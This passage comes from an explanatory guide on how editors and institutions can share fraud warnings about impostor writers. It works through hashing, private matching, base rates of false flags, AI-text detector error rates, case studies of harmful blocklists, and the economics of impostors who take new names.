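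Hashing protects the list against a casual reader, since someone who sees it on a colleague's screen or receives it by mistake learns nothing from a column of 64-character codes. But a thief can still guess the entries, as with an escrow's codes. A modern graphics card computes billions of ordinary hashes a second, so a thief with a billion leaked addresses could uncover most of the list in minutes. Phone numbers are even easier to guess, because there are only a billion possible British mobile numbers. Deliberately slow hash functions help against mass guessing. At a tenth of a second each, a billion guesses would take one processor core about three years. But slow hashing doesn't stop a member from checking whether a particular freelancer is listed, since that takes a single guess.

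A secret key stops thieves here too, but every member who holds it can still guess. It is safer to leave the key with one trusted person or service that answers lookups, limits how many each member can make, and records them all.

Private matching lets two organisations compare lists without showing them to each other. In one common method, the college picks a secret number *a* and the other side picks a secret number *b*. The college turns an applicant's address into a large number *h*, raises it to the power *a* and sends the result. The other side raises that to the power *b*, which gives *h*^(*ab*), and sends it back. The other side also turns its own listed addresses into numbers in the same way, raises them to *b* and sends them to the college, which raises them to *a*. The order of the two steps does not affect the result, so an address on both lists produces the same final number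 from each. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secret numbers. The college learns which of its applicants match and how long the other list is, and the other side learns only how many addresses the college sent.

This method is worth the trouble when both sides hold many records and have good reason to keep the non-matching ones private, such as when a college checks 20,000 applicants against several hundred suspect accounts. A member can still cheat by submitting guessed addresses, so the group needs to limit lookups here as well. The method also can't show whether an entry is true, and a false accusation matches as reliably as a correct one. Ten magazines with a few cases a year should instead ask one another about specific addresses.

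### What the receiver should do

A receiver first searches their own files for the indicators, not the name. A match on a name or phrase shows almost nothing, but a match on an email address or payment account shows that the same one was used at both institutions.

The next step is a check that relies on nothing from the signal or the pitch. George Driscoll, a public relations manager who wanted comment on food trends, heard from a supposed pastry chef who had little social media presence. According to Press Gazette, he saved her phone number and looked at her WhatsApp profile photograph, which showed a man. A reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, showed that the man did search-engine marketing for the chef's recipe blog. Driscoll needed only a phone and a few minutes for the check, and he had the evidence himself.

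The best way to check someone with an established career is to message them through a second channel that an impostor does not control. Looi's team plans to verify journalists through whichever service they use, such as LinkedIn, WhatsApp or Signal. He had heard at a conference that Science now insists on a video call with every journalist. Some editors there had discussed asking people to touch their face on camera to expose an AI filter, but several told him that the newest filters pass that test. In his LinkedIn poll, which drew nine votes, direct messages came slightly ahead of video calls. The contact details for the message must come from somewhere other than the pitch, such as the journalist's own website or an editor who has met them. A known contributor's change of bank account should prompt the same check.

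The receiver then asks the person about the discrepancy, ideally with an open question such as "Your invoice is in another name, can you tell me why?" The receiver should allow at least a week for an answer and accept it in writing, since a nervous speaker of a second language may do badly on the phone. The receiver need not reveal who sent the signal, although the law may sometimes require telling a refused applicant that outside information played a part.

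The receiver should base the decision on their own findings. If the check turns up nothing wrong and the person's answer makes sense, the person should get the same treatment as any other newcomer. If the receiver has no time to check, they shouldn't use the signal. In either case, the receiver can still decline a weak pitch on its merits.

Afterwards the receiver records one of four outcomes and reports it to the sender: confirmed by its own evidence, explained, unresolved, or not checked. The list omits "refused" because that doesn't show why the receiver refused. Undark also received a pitch from the false Caroline Williams, and turned it down because the idea did not suit the magazine. A group that counted refusals would have counted Undark's as support for a suspicion that nobody there had. When the outcome is "explained", the sender should immediately tell everyone who received the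 signal.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when repeated information is mistaken for independent confirmation. Suppose a magazine warns others about a writer because of one odd invoice. A second magazine refuses the writer because of that warning and logs the refusal. A third editor searches the database, finds two entries and concludes that two magazines have caught the writer. That editor also refuses the writer and logs it, so the database now has three entries based on the same invoice.

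Counting the same evidence more than once can distort a judgement. Suppose that 5% of unknown writers who pitch to a magazine are impostors, and that mismatched invoices are five times as common among impostors as among honest writers. One mismatch raises the chance that a writer is an impostor to about 21%, which justifies a phone call. If the editor counts that mismatch twice, the chance appears to be 57%, and if three times, 87%, even though the editor has learned nothing new.

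The field for earlier signals prevents this. Each record gets a number, and each observer lists the numbers of any signals they had read before making their own observation. If a refusal rests only on signal 14, the group attaches it to signal 14 as an outcome and does not count it as a new signal. If the second magazine called the employers itself and got the same denial, its record is worth having, but the two records still confirm a single fact. The numbers don't reveal who sent a signal, so this also works for groups whose members report anonymously.

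The editors who alerted Caroline Williams made independent reports, because each magazine had received its own emails from the impostor. Reports are harder to keep independent once a warning has circulated, because an editor who has read that a writer is suspect will notice clumsy phrases they would otherwise overlook. When an indicator matches, a receiver can reduce this effect by writing down what is in their own file before opening the other editor's account.

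The field also makes corrections possible. If the sender withdraws signal 14 because the spouse's invoice was genuine, the list operator can search for that number, find every record whose observer had read the signal, and ask each observer what evidence remains without it.

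## How many honest people a shared list will catch, and what happens to them

A group can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. It can estimate how many unnoticed mistakes its list contains from the base rate of fraud, the share of frauds that its members' checks catch, and the share of honest people those checks wrongly flag.

### One magazine

Suppose a magazine gets 1,000 submissions, of which 5% are fraudulent. Its check catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 40 of the 50 fraudulent submissions and 9.5 of the 950 honest ones, so about 81% of its 49.5 flags are correct.

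A 1% false positive rate means that 1% of honest submissions are flagged. People often take it to mean that 99% of flags are right, but here 19% are wrong.

If only 0.5% of 1,000 submissions are fraudulent, the same check flags 4 of the 5 frauds and about 10 of the 995 honest submissions. Only 29% of its flags are then correct, even though its error rates have not changed.

The check flags 80% of frauds and 1% of honest submissions, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 80. If 5% of submissions are fraudulent, the odds are 1 to 19 before a flag and 80 to 19 after it, which is an 81% chance of fraud. If 0.5% are fraudulent, the odds are 1 to 199 before a flag and 80 to 199 after it, which is a 29% chance. Correct flags outnumber wrong ones only when more than one submission in 81, or about 1.2%, is fraudulent.

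A magazine that doesn't know its base rate can estimate it from the share of submissions it flags. It subtracts the 1% false positive rate from that share and divides the result by 0.79, the difference between the 80% detection rate and the 1% false positive rate. If it flags 4.95% of submissions, the base rate is 5%, and if it flags 1.4%, the base rate is about 0.5%. To measure the false positive rate, the magazine can run its check on old work by contributors it knows personally. If the check flags none of 300 such pieces, the rate is probably below 1%.

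Even similar institutions can have very different base rates. Fortune (2025) reported that software that looks for invented applicants at California's community colleges flagged 7.6% of 320,487 applications in the Santa Barbara district and 21.4% of 113,204 in Ventura County. If that software had the magazine's error rates, about 88% of the Santa Barbara flags and 96% of the Ventura flags would be right, but Santa Barbara would still have wrongly flagged about 2,900 people.

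### Twenty magazines

Suppose twenty magazines with equally good checks pool their flags, and an honest writer submits to all of them. Each check has a 99% chance of passing the writer. If the checks err independently, the chance that all twenty pass the writer is 0.99^20, or 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance of at least one false flag. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19, or 16.5%, because any of the twenty checks could be the one that errs, and the chance of two or more is 1.7%.

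An honest writer's risk of being falsely flagged grows with every submission. A freelancer who sends out a hundred pitches has a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, so a list without expiry dates would eventually include most of the busiest honest writers.

Two independent flags are much stronger evidence than one. At a base rate of 5%, the first flag raises the odds of fraud from 1:19 to 80:19. The second multiplies them by 80 again, to 6,400:19, which is a probability of about 99.7%. At a base rate of 0.5%, two flags still give a probability of 97%.

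Those percentages apply to a writer whom only two magazines have checked. An impostor who tried all twenty magazines under one name would collect about sixteen flags, so a writer with two flags and eighteen clean checks is almost certainly honest. If the list records only flags, someone who sees two entries can't tell whether two magazines or twenty have checked the writer.

The next table shows what happens if 1,000 writers each submit to all twenty magazines and 50 of the writers are impostors who keep the same name throughout.

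| Rule that each magazine follows | Impostors it refuses | Honest writers it refuses | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only on its own flag | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Refuse anyone with at least one flag in the pool | 50 | 173 | 22% |
| Refuse anyone with at least two flags | 50 | 16 | 76% |
| Refuse anyone with at least three flags | 50 | 1 | 98% |

Refusing writers after a single flag is far worse than having no shared list. Each magazine would stop ten more impostors but refuse about 163 more honest writers. If 0.5% of writers were impostors, about 97% of the people on a single-flag list would be honest. Requiring three flags works very well, but only if the magazines' errors are independent.

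### Why a second flag often adds little

Errors are least independent when members run the same detector on the same text. If all twenty magazines put one essay through the same software, they get the same answer twenty times. About 1% of honest writers then receive twenty flags each, and the others receive none. Flags after the first add no information, so the probability of fraud stays at 81% under every rule in the table, even though twenty flags look like overwhelming proof to a receiver.

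Different detectors can also make the same mistakes. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. According to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), the 18 essays had low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict their wording. A writer with a limited vocabulary produces such wording in every pitch, so the same person keeps getting flagged.

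Better detectors have since replaced those seven, and the leading ones often agree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, gave the same verdict on 88% of 1,000 news articles. Accurate detectors would agree often even if their errors were unrelated, so that figure doesn't show how often both are wrong about the same person. An editor who confirms a Pangram flag with GPTZero should assume that their false flags overlap to some degree. Suppose that an honest writer with one false flag has a 25% chance of getting another, instead of the 1% chance they would have if the checks were independent. The second flag then multiplies the odds of fraud by 3.2, which raises the probability of fraud to 93% at a base rate of 5% but only 56% at 0.5%.

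Shared prejudice has the same effect and is harder to see. Suppose 100 of the 950 honest writers work in a second language, and every magazine's check flags 6% of them and 0.4% of the others. Each magazine still flags about 9.5 honest people, so no editor would notice anything unusual. But over twenty magazines, 34% of the second-language writers get two or more false flags, compared with 0.3% of the others. Under the three-flag rule, the magazines would now refuse about twelve honest writers, nearly all of them from the second-language group.

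Unequal suspicion of this kind probably exists in schools. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said this. The accounts were self-reported, and some of the teenagers may have been guilty, but that would explain the gap only if guilt or honesty about it differed by race.

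Members also copy one another's reports, which can turn one mistake into several entries. A group can reduce all these problems by counting a second flag only when it rests on a different kind of evidence. If the first flag came from a detector score, for example, the second could come from a payment account already linked to another name.

### How often AI-text detectors are wrong

The magazine's 1% was an assumption, but recent studies have measured how often AI-text detectors wrongly flag human writing. The studies in the table below used writing from before ChatGPT or, in one case, before 2023, so any flag could be treated as a mistake.

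In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago set each detector's cut-off score on the same texts they tested it on, which makes the results look better than they should. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026, Harvard and New York University) used applications to a public policy master's programme, each with several essays. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of scholarly articles at the University of Notre Dame. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), of Chung-Ang University in Seoul and Wordvice, a company that sells English editing, tested 13 publicly available research detectors and no commercial ones.

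| Who ran the test | Human writing they tested | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews | Pangram 0–0.8%, OriginalityAI 0–2.2%, GPTZero 0–2.4%, depending on the genre; the open-source RoBERTa 31–78% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants in 2020–2022 | Pangram 0.3% of applicants, GPTZero 0.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 article summaries from 2013–2015 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% |
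| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 published authors | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% (10% of fiction) |
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts by second-language writers from 2018–2022 | Four detectors under 1%, three 17–25%, six 88–100% |

The best commercial detectors therefore do at least as well as the magazine's check in most of these tests. Detectors with a zero in the table may still make errors. Finding none in 495 texts is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean about six of the magazine's 950 honest writers being wrongly flagged. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero, but on 200 texts, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%.

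Error rates also depend on how people use the detector. Isley and colleagues found a higher error rate per applicant than per essay, because each extra essay is another chance of an error. They counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts. When they also counted less confident verdicts and texts rated as a mix of human and AI writing, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold. An editor who reports that "GPTZero flagged it" should also give the exact verdict and the number of pieces tested.

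#### Second-language and autistic writers

How often detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language depends heavily on the tool. Isley and colleagues found no higher error rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Al Ali and colleagues, at Charles University in Prague and the University of Oslo, tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. They suggest that learners' grammar mistakes make their Czech harder to predict, offsetting the effect of a small vocabulary. Pangram reports that on longer English texts its own detector falsely flags 0.02% of second-language writing, while Turnitin, a rival widely used by colleges, falsely flags 1.4% of second-language writing and 1.3% of native speakers' writing. These figures come from a vendor comparing itself with a competitor, but they are consistent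 with the independent tests. The large gap between the two groups in 2023 has mostly gone from the leading commercial products.

A volunteer with no budget may well pick a free detector, where the danger of false flags remains. Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited by hand. Editing cut the false flag rate from 16.7% to 7.6% with one detector, MAGE, but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% with another, Fast-DetectGPT. Whether paying an editor would help an honest researcher therefore depended on which detector the journal used.

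Chambers and Kelley, at George Mason University, tested the common complaint that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. They ran nearly 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is small, some posts may have come from AI, and few people would choose that detector today. But a list that collects flags over many submissions would magnify even a small difference.

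#### AI-edited text and disguised text

A detector can also flag honest writers who did use AI. Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the 2013–2015 summaries to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero 38%. If 95 of the magazine's 950 honest writers had polished their work that way, Pangram would flag 61 of them and GPTZero 36 at those rates. Only 40% to 53% of all flags would then point to fraud, even if the detector never flagged human writing. The rewriting went beyond correcting grammar, so writers who use AI more lightly would probably be flagged less often.

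Operators can also disguise their text. When Karr and colleagues ran AI text through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites it to avoid detection, Pangram and GPTZero caught less than 4% of it. If every operator used such a program, the magazine would catch 2 of its 50 frauds and still flag 9.5 honest people, so about 17% of its flags would be correct. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram held up well against a different program, StealthGPT. A list built on detector scores could therefore lose most of its accuracy when a new tool becomes popular, even if its members change nothing.

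Human judgement is not a reliable way to identify AI-written text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When officers leaned towards thinking an essay was AI-written, GPTZero agreed 68% of the time, so their suspicion roughly doubled the odds that it was. If only 5% of the essays had been AI-written, about one suspicion in ten would have been right.

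### What happened to people on real lists

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which listed Ramirez as a possible match for a similar, but not identical, name on the US Treasury's list of people with whom American companies may not do business. The dealer refused to sell him the car on credit because he was on the "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021), and the couple bought it in his wife's name only, according to the Federalist Society.

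Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of false alert in their files. TransUnion had given 1,853 of those files to other businesses, and the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that only those people could sue for damages. TransUnion argued that the alert was technically true because it called each person only a potential match, but the Court rejected this argument (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). Very few car buyers are on the Treasury's list, so nearly every match on a common name will be false. The alert justified only a check, but the dealer refused to sell to Ramirez because of it.

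The Dutch tax office kept a larger list, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), where it recorded signs of fraud from November 2013 to February 2020. The list contained about 270,000 people. They included minors, and parents wrongly caught up in a childcare benefits scandal, according to Dutch News' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021). NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reported that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbor could be enough to put someone on the list, and that nobody could get off it. Many employees could look people up. The public learned of the list only because journalists exposed it.

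The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €3.7 million, about €14 for each person on the list. The authority's chairman said people were "often wrongly labeled as fraudsters, with dire consequences" (Associated Press, 2022). He did not say how many entries were wrong, and an office that accepts anonymous tips and never removes anyone is unlikely to find out. A magazine's mistakes do less damage because it cannot investigate anyone's taxes, but a group of editors could easily repeat each of those practices in a spreadsheet.

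Fraud operators enroll "ghost students", which are invented or stolen identities, in colleges to collect financial aid. At City College of San Francisco, 2,459 of 28,058 students were under suspicion in fall 2025, and staff confirmed 112 cases of aid fraud, according to The Guardsman's *City College Strengthens Defense Against 'Ghost Students'*. Not all of the other 2,347 were innocent, since a fake student who never gets aid doesn't become a confirmed case. Still, a college that reported all 2,459 as frauds would send about 21 unproven accusations for every proven one.

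Some of the college's suspects were real students. The Guardsman's *CCSF and State Officials Block Over 25,000 Fraudulent Enrollments* reported that better filters had cut the false positive rate from 3% to 1%. The college still flags up to 280 real students if that 1% is a share of all legitimate students, or about 25 if it is a share of the flags. Anyone who quotes an error rate should make clear which they mean. The college denies suspected ghost students access to its email and other systems, so a real student whom the filter flags could miss the message explaining how to prove who they are.

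Twitter users subscribed to shared blocklists to block many accounts at once, mostly to avoid harassment. For *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues interviewed both subscribers and people the lists blocked. Many of the blocked people felt that blocking them was unnecessary and unfair. The interviewees didn't agree on what harassment was, and editors would have the same problem with AI use. The interviews can't show how many entries were mistaken, because people who feel wronged are probably more willing to talk to researchers.

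The organisers of OSCON, a conference for open-source programmers, also tried a shared Twitter blocklist. Simmons, who turned it off after the event, told Slate (2015) that it was "too wide of a net" for an organisation, though he would accept the compromise if he were being harassed as an individual. A conference that blocks someone by mistake may shut out an attendee or a speaker, whereas an individual who does so misses a few messages.

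### The harm of missing fraud

Honest people are also harmed when gatekeepers miss fraud. At one community college in the San Francisco Bay Area, a 50-place online class filled within minutes and another 100 people joined the waiting list. Only six of them were real students, according to ABC30's *'Ghost Students'*. A student who can't get into a required class may have to graduate later. Fortune (2025) described a woman who discovered that somebody had taken out a loan of over $9,000 in her name for study at a California college. Victims can spend months getting these loans cancelled.

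The class also shows that base rates matter when a check clears someone. If the magazine's check ran on those 150 people, it would miss about 29 of the 144 fakes and pass the six real students, so more than 80% of the people it passed would be fake. A college in that position would do better to ask everyone for proof of identity than to search for suspects, provided that real students without standard documents can prove who they are another way. The Ingleside Light's *Crime Ring Still Jamming Up Students Enrolling In City College Courses* describes teachers at City College of San Francisco who had to review their class lists repeatedly by hand.

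Magazines usually face less harm from each fraud. A magazine that misses a fake persona may lose a fee, have to publish a retraction and suffer some embarrassment, and the persona takes a place that an honest writer could have had. If losing a place hurts an honest writer about as much as being wrongly refused, a single magazine whose flags are 81% right does more good than harm by acting on them, but sharing the flags changes that balance.

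Suppose the magazine sends its 49.5 flags to the other nineteen, and each of them refuses everyone named. Each magazine's own check would have caught 32 of the 40 impostors anyway, so the warning stops only 8 more at each, or 152 in all. Each magazine also refuses 9.5 honest writers, nearly all of whom would have passed its own check, which adds about 179 wrongful refusals across the nineteen. The list therefore adds more wrongful refusals than the number of frauds it stops, even though 81% of its entries are right. This assumes that the impostors approach all the magazines under the same names, and the benefit shrinks if they switch.

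The balance reverses if the first magazine investigates before it warns anyone. Suppose it spends an hour on each flag, calling an employer or asking the writer to explain, and that this clears 90% of the honest writers and, by mistake, 10% of the impostors. It then warns the other nineteen magazines about 36 impostors and, on average, one honest person. Those magazines stop about 137 more frauds and wrongly refuse about 18 more people, even if they do no checking themselves. The investigations take the first magazine about fifty hours in total.

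## Operators who keep changing names

The magazine that investigated before it warned anyone stopped about 137 frauds at nineteen other magazines and caused about 18 wrongful refusals. That result depended on every impostor keeping one name. If seven in eight impostors took a new name for each magazine, the same warning would stop about 17 frauds, but wrongful refusals would stay at about 18 because honest people rarely change their names.

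A list of names therefore mainly affects people who need to keep theirs, including a few dishonest ones. Afroz and colleagues collected complaints from open-source maintainers about contributors who use AI to fill their GitHub profiles for job applications. Those contributors want to keep their accounts, so refusals under those names hurt them. An operator who wants to be paid for an essay needs the name only until the payment arrives.

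### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) analyzes who bears the burden when anyone can get a new name for free. In its model, a large group plays a game in rounds. In each round, players are paired at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns one point. If both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns two points and the other loses one. After each round, some players leave and an equal number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can see a name's full history, but not who is behind it.

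When players can't change names, a simple rule deters cheating. Players cooperate with everybody, including newcomers, except a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains one extra point but loses it in the next round, when the others retaliate.

This rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat for the extra point and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. In theory, the players could prevent this by threatening that everyone will cheat forever after a single act of cheating. But in a large group, someone soon cheats by pressing the wrong key or because they enjoy causing trouble, and cooperation ends for everyone.

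When players can change names, cooperation can still be sustained by a rule that newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway. If 10% of players leave after each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. At that rate, a player who cheats and returns under a new name loses, on average, the point they gained. An honest newcomer earns about zero points on average in the first round, while an established player earns slightly more than one. The group loses about 5% of what it could have earned with fixed names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better.

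Gatekeepers can do a little better than the players in the model, because they can check a pitch before they accept it, whereas the players learn about a cheat only afterwards. An editor who stops taking pitches from strangers imposes the highest possible dues on newcomers. The model shows why this may be a sensible choice rather than mere prejudice.

Friedman and Resnick also describe an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. Somebody who claimed to be a 15-year-old girl deceived the group for months. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator proof that they had premature babies. Many parents stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some honest newcomers with sick babies.

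### How many names one person can hold

In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked how many identities one participant in a computer network can pass off as separate if no trusted authority certifies who is who. His proofs translate fairly easily to gatekeepers.

If a gatekeeper tests newcomers by making them spend something, such as time or money, someone with ten times the resources of the poorest honest newcomer can pass as ten people. If the gatekeeper tests newcomers one after another, one person can pass as any number of people by reusing the same resources. For example, an editor who holds ten voice calls on ten different days may have spoken to the same person each time.

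Vouching doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a group admits anyone whom three members recommend, three dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like. If members don't coordinate, one outsider could also get ten names accepted in a group of thirty by approaching a different three members under each name.

Douceur concludes that a large network without an identity authority can't keep out impostors who use several names. His proofs concern computers, which have no faces or passports to check, so ten editors who meet in person are in a better position. But the proofs apply closely to an editor who knows contributors only by email.

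### When an attempt pays

An operator profits from an attempt, on average, when

*chance of success × payoff > entry cost + cost of a new persona*

If an operator earns $230 for an essay and one pitch in twenty succeeds, each attempt is worth $11.50 on average. If AI produces a new biography and portrait for about 50 cents, the gatekeeper has to impose an entry cost of more than $11 to make the attempt unprofitable.

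An honest beginner may have the same one-in-twenty chance of selling a pitch. At $11 a pitch, they would spend $220 to earn $230, and they would still have to do the work. A beginner who sells one pitch in fifty would spend $550 to earn the same $230. So any charge per pitch that removes the operator's profit takes nearly everything the beginner earns.

Gatekeepers can avoid this by lowering the operator's chance of success. For example, an editor can call a named source, which costs the beginner nothing. If the call cuts the operator's chance from 5% to 0.5%, the attempt is worth $1.15, and an entry cost of 65 cents removes the profit.

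Institutions can also charge for each new name instead of each pitch. Suppose a newcomer must spend $50 worth of time or money once, before their first pitch. A beginner who sends fifty pitches under one name spends $1 per pitch. An operator whose persona lasts four pitches before exposure spends $12.50 per pitch and loses money. If the persona lasts twenty pitches, the operator spends only $2.50 per pitch and makes a profit.

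Shared warnings shorten the time an operator can use a persona. They achieve little if a new persona costs 50 cents, because the operator can buy one for every pitch, but they achieve much more if new names cost more. A group that wants its warnings to deter operators should therefore consider the cost of entering under a new name before it builds a list.

Entry costs alone can't deter fraud when the payoff is large. A 5% chance of a $9,000 student loan is worth $450, and a college that charged every applicant that much would turn away the students the loans are meant to help.

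### What operators change and what they reuse

Security analysts rank details about an attacker by how much trouble it causes the attacker when a defender recognises them. The security specialist David Bianco explains the ranking in FireEye's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2014). At the bottom are hashes, the codes that identify an exact file. A hash is almost never wrong, but any change to the file produces a new one. Internet addresses and domain names come next, followed by traces that the attacker's activity leaves behind, and then the attacker's tools. At the top are habits of working, which an attacker can change only by retraining.

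Gatekeepers see similar layers, though the match is loose.

| Level of the pyramid | What a gatekeeper might see | What it costs to replace | Which honest people might share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | An identical passage or image file | Nothing | A writer whose work the operator stole |
| Address or domain | An email address or personal website | Minutes and perhaps a small fee | People who share a domain |
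| Trace | The same page design or document layout | Some care with each persona | Anyone who bought the same template |
| Tool | Signs of one program behind many pitches | A new program and time to learn it | Other users of that program |
| Way of working | Email contact only, sources nobody can reach | A new kind of fraud | Shy people, and reporters with secret sources |

The last column matters more for people than for computer networks. False positives usually increase towards the top of the pyramid, according to *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a guide from the body that sets internet standards. An operator may keep refusing to appear on video while going through a hundred email addresses, but many honest people refuse too. Paine therefore recommends combining such details.

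Easily changed details are still worth recording, since operators don't always change them. Paine advises removing them once they are out of date, since an abandoned email address, for example, may later belong to someone else.

Press Gazette investigated fake experts whose promoters keep changing email addresses. In the same investigation, Waugh reports that three agencies that had sent British newspapers doubtful stories used the same website design, and that all three sites appeared unfinished. A shared design proves little on its own, but it gave reporters a reason to look at the three agencies together.

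#### Following the money

Bianco's pyramid deals with break-ins and leaves out payment accounts, but for gatekeepers they belong near the top. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), by He and Loh, who work on fraud at the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, explains why. It argues that an organised operation can't be large, cheap and spread across many payout points all at once. Fake accounts get cheaper in bulk, but merchant accounts and bank cards don't, because each needs its own identity check. Large, cheap operations therefore send the proceeds of many accounts to a few places.

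The method used at Grab starts with a sign that is weak evidence on its own, such as a customer paying mostly with a promotional code. In one incident, only 16% of the customers with that sign were fraudsters. The method then compares the share of each driver's or merchant's customers who show the sign with the usual share across the platform. If 99% of the payments to one shop come from tampered phones, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. When Grab flagged only the suspicious customers of drivers and merchants with unusually high shares, more than 91% of its flags were correct, and it still caught over 99% of the known fraudsters.

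A second incident involved stolen credit cards. The method flagged 466 customers of seven merchants, but only 81 were on the police's list of confirmed fraudsters. He and Loh sampled 20 of the other 385 and found that Grab had closed all 20 accounts in the following fifteen months. That suggests the police list was incomplete, but it is not independent proof, because Grab both suspected the customers and closed their accounts.

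The method needs a lot of data. In a test with planted fraudsters, it and three alternatives failed when the planted accounts had few connections to one another. He and Loh also expect it to work less well where operators can cash out without identity checks, such as through loosely regulated cryptocurrency services.

A group of ten magazines has far fewer payments than Grab, but it can apply the same idea by hand. Suppose 10% of honest new writers have left no trace online, and twelve bylines share one payment account. Normally, one or two of the twelve would have no trace online. If nine have none, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in a million. But a cooperative that collects fees for writers in a country with poor banking could produce the same pattern, since its members might well have little presence online. An editor should ask the account holder before drawing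 any conclusion.

Some operators never receive money from a gatekeeper. The promoters of fake experts want links to a client's website, so that website serves as the identifier in place of a payment account.

### Linking personas by writing style

Writing style is a poor basis for linking personas on a shared list, even though habits of punctuation and phrasing seem hard to hide. Comparing the work of 1,000 writers means comparing 499,500 pairs. Even a method that wrongly matched only one pair in a thousand would produce about 500 false links.

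AI makes both kinds of error worse. An operator can have a model write each persona's pitches in a different style, and two honest people who polish their English with the same chatbot may begin to sound alike.

A correct match can also do harm. Some people keep two names for good reasons, and linking the names may reveal who they are to someone they are avoiding. In *The Yes Men and the Women Men Don't See*, the legal scholar Tushnet (2014) discusses Alice Sheldon, who published science fiction as James Tiptree Jr. Tushnet describes a pseudonym as a way of taking part while remaining unseen, and thinks it worth having even though a determined investigator can often find out who is behind it. When Google's social network required real names, some people said they used another name because someone had stalked them. Friedman and Resnick point out that support forums for people with AIDS could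 not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

An editor can reasonably compare two pitches already linked by a shared payment account. Running every contributor's work through style-matching software is harder to justify, because it would expose honest pseudonyms to find a few dishonest ones. If an editor discovers that a contributor uses a second name, they should leave it out of any signal unless it was part of a deception.

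### Answers that do not depend on catching names

Gatekeepers can instead change what they require of anyone using a new name before letting them in. The main options burden honest newcomers in different ways.

| Answer | What a new name costs the operator | What an honest beginner pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | A member's endorsement | The effort of finding someone to endorse them | Insiders tend to favour people like themselves |
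| Identity check | A real or stolen identity | Privacy, and documents they may not have | Stolen identities can pass |
| Fee or deposit | Money | The same money, which may mean more to them | Excludes poorer people |
| Proof of engagement | Time spent answering questions | About the same time | AI can write the answers |
| Limit on newcomers | Little, if the limit applies to each name | Delay | Operators can use more names |

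**Identity checks** address Douceur's problem directly because they bring in an authority that knows who each person is. They suit employers and colleges, which have to establish identity anyway. A passport copy is a lot for a magazine to demand for one essay, and the magazine then has to keep it safe.

Ford and Strauss, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the problem with online anonymity is usually that people can discard their identities. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each leaves with one online persona. Nobody can attend as two people at the same time, so the party meets the requirement in Douceur's proofs that everyone be tested at once.

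Friedman and Resnick's version needs an intermediary and cryptography, which they explain with a carbon-paper analogy. An applicant writes a chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has never asked for a pseudonym in that community, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to the community. The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one. The applicant should wait before using it, or the intermediary could guess from the timing which pseudonym is theirs.

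A group of magazines could in principle issue irreplaceable pseudonyms, which would let writers keep their pen names while making bans enforceable. But a writer banned by mistake couldn't start again under a new name, so no group should issue these pseudonyms without a working appeal process.

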